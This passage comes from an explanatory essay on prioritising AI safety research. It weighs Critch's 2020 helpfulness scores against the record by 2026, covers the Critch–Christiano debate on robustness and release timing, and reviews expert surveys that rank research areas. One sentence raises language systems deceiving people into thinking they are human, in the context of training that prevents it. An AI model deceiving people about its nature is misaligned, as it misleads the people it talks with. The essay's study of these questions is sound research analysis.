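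Paul Christiano, who had led the 2017 work on preference training, disagreed with Critch in the comments. Their dispute about robustness depends on how companies decide when to release a product. Critch assumed that they wait until it is reliable enough, so research on robustness would lead them to release it earlier without making the released product more reliable. Christiano thought companies weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed.

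Suppose a system scores 80 for reliability and 60 for speed, and each score rises by 5 points a year. A breakthrough then adds 5 points to reliability.

| Release rule | Without the breakthrough | With the breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Critch: release when reliability reaches 85 | After 1 year, reliability 85 | Immediately, reliability 85 |
| Christiano: release when reliability plus speed reaches 150 | After 1 year, reliability 85 | After half a year, reliability 87.5 |

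The breakthrough only brings the release forward under Critch's rule, while under Christiano's it brings the release forward by six months and also makes the released product more reliable. Critch replied that reliability matters so much in real decisions that he treats it as the only factor.

Christiano also defended alignment research in general, which Critch had called mostly unhelpful for existential safety. Christiano argued that very capable systems are less likely to do things nobody wants if developers can better control what those systems are trying to do. Critch answered that giving everyone an obedient AI system does not automatically make society safer, and that he worried most about failures other than a single system disobeying its user. Christiano suspected that they disagreed mostly because they estimated the size of each risk differently.

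Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, challenged the 1/10 scores on Critch's own terms. Governments tend to ask for vague properties, such as fairness. To meet such a request, a developer could collect examples of behaviour that does and doesn't qualify, use preference learning to train a system to behave in the qualifying way, and use robustness research to make that behaviour hold in new situations. Shah expected that within a decade these methods would almost always stop language systems from deceiving people into thinking they were human, for instance. Developers now train their main chatbots to say that they are AI when someone sincerely asks, which supports Shah's argument.

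### The scores in 2026

Critch's 2020 predictions about events have held up well. He expected preference learning to take off in the 2020s, mainly in commercial products, and it did. He also expected companies to take up interpretability. Anthropic now uses it in alignment audits, although Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* (2025) notes that Google DeepMind has pulled back from some of this work.

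The helpfulness scores are much harder to assess:

| Area and score | Record by 2026 | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Preference learning, 1/10 | Used on deployed models | Whether safer behaviour outweighs faster AI development |
| Out-of-distribution robustness, 1/10 | Special training methods rarely beat ordinary training | Whether progress made products safer or only earlier |
| Side-effect minimisation, 4/10 | No well-known use on a deployed model | Whether the methods will suit AI agents that act on their own |
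| Interpretability, 8/10 | Used on deployed models | Whether the audits prevented any harm |
| Accountability, 8/10 | No law traced to this research in the sources on Critch's scores | Whether research made any rule easier to pass |

Critch ranked preference learning and side-effect minimisation in the wrong order if use is the only measure. That does not show he was wrong, because he expected people to use preference learning but thought this would do little good. Checking his score of 1/10 for preference learning would require knowing how much existential risk there would have been without the research. Nobody can observe that, and the absence of a catastrophe so far is consistent with a score of 1 or 9.

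The dispute over robustness is easier to test. If Critch is right, successive products should be about equally reliable at release, however much the research improves, whereas Christiano's view implies that they should become more reliable. Rising customer standards could also make products more reliable, so a good test would have to allow for them.

Even the neglect forecasts for 2030 depend on Critch's judgment, because he defines neglect as technical progress relative to how much he thinks is needed. He explicitly distinguishes this from unpopularity, so counting papers in 2030 will not settle whether he was right. Asking him to score the areas again would at least show how well he predicted his own later view.

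The 8/10 for interpretability also covers very different methods. Cynthia Rudin, who advocates building models that are simple enough to understand from the start, co-wrote four of the seven papers Critch listed as especially valuable in that area. Anthropic's audits instead rely on methods for looking inside large, opaque models. Only one paper on the list, by Chris Olah and colleagues, represents that line of work. Someone who entered the field because of the score could easily have chosen a method that the auditors never used.

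### Expert surveys

Larger groups have since rated research areas. For *Expert Survey* (2025), O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues invited 515 researchers to assess 105 areas of AI reliability and security, and 53 took part between December 2024 and March 2025. For each area they assessed, the experts rated two statements from 1 to 5: that solving its core problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage, and that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. The two average ratings were multiplied to give each area a "promise" score out of 25.

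Evaluation and monitoring ranked highest, while traditional machine learning theory, such as the study of why very large networks generalise well, ranked near the bottom. This is the survey's most relevant result for undirected research, and it carries some weight because the experts rated only fields they had chosen as their own. But the two-year window disadvantages slow research, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge. If payoffs took ten years on average, fewer than one in five would arrive within two years.

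The rankings are also fragile. The top area, forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow, scored 21.25. Only three experts rated its importance, and all of them gave it a 5. If one more expert had rated its importance 3, its score would have fallen to 19.13, putting it in a tie for fourth place. The researchers excluded 29 areas because too few people had rated them.

For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), 14 workshop participants scored areas for importance, and seven other experts judged how hard the work in each would be. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* reports that many of the most important areas were also among the hardest. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts about risks, not about how well any research reduces them. It notes that opinions on risks such as misalignment are especially hard to calibrate because there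 are no historical base rates. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which more than 100 people from 13 countries discussed at a meeting in May, covers only safety research on general-purpose AI; a similar scope in 1996 would have excluded sparse coding.

More respondents would not necessarily make such opinions more reliable. If the errors of any two experts have a correlation of ρ, then n experts provide as much information as

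n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, which is an invented figure, 16 experts are worth about 2.9 independent ones, and no number of experts is worth more than 3.3. Shared errors are a real possibility in AI safety. Transformer describes a small community whose members often know, fund and live with one another, and reports complaints from language researchers that newcomers to interpretability reinvent existing methods. People who don't know the older work will also underestimate how much of it could help them.

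Surveys of researchers' expectations can be used to test how well researchers predict which work will pay off, though only outcomes can show how often it does. The 2025 ratings are on record, so someone could sample papers from that year in high-rated and low-rated areas and check in 2035 how many from each group had reached a specified level of payoff. They would need to compare payoffs per paper or per dollar, because funders who follow the ratings will give the high-rated areas more chances to succeed.
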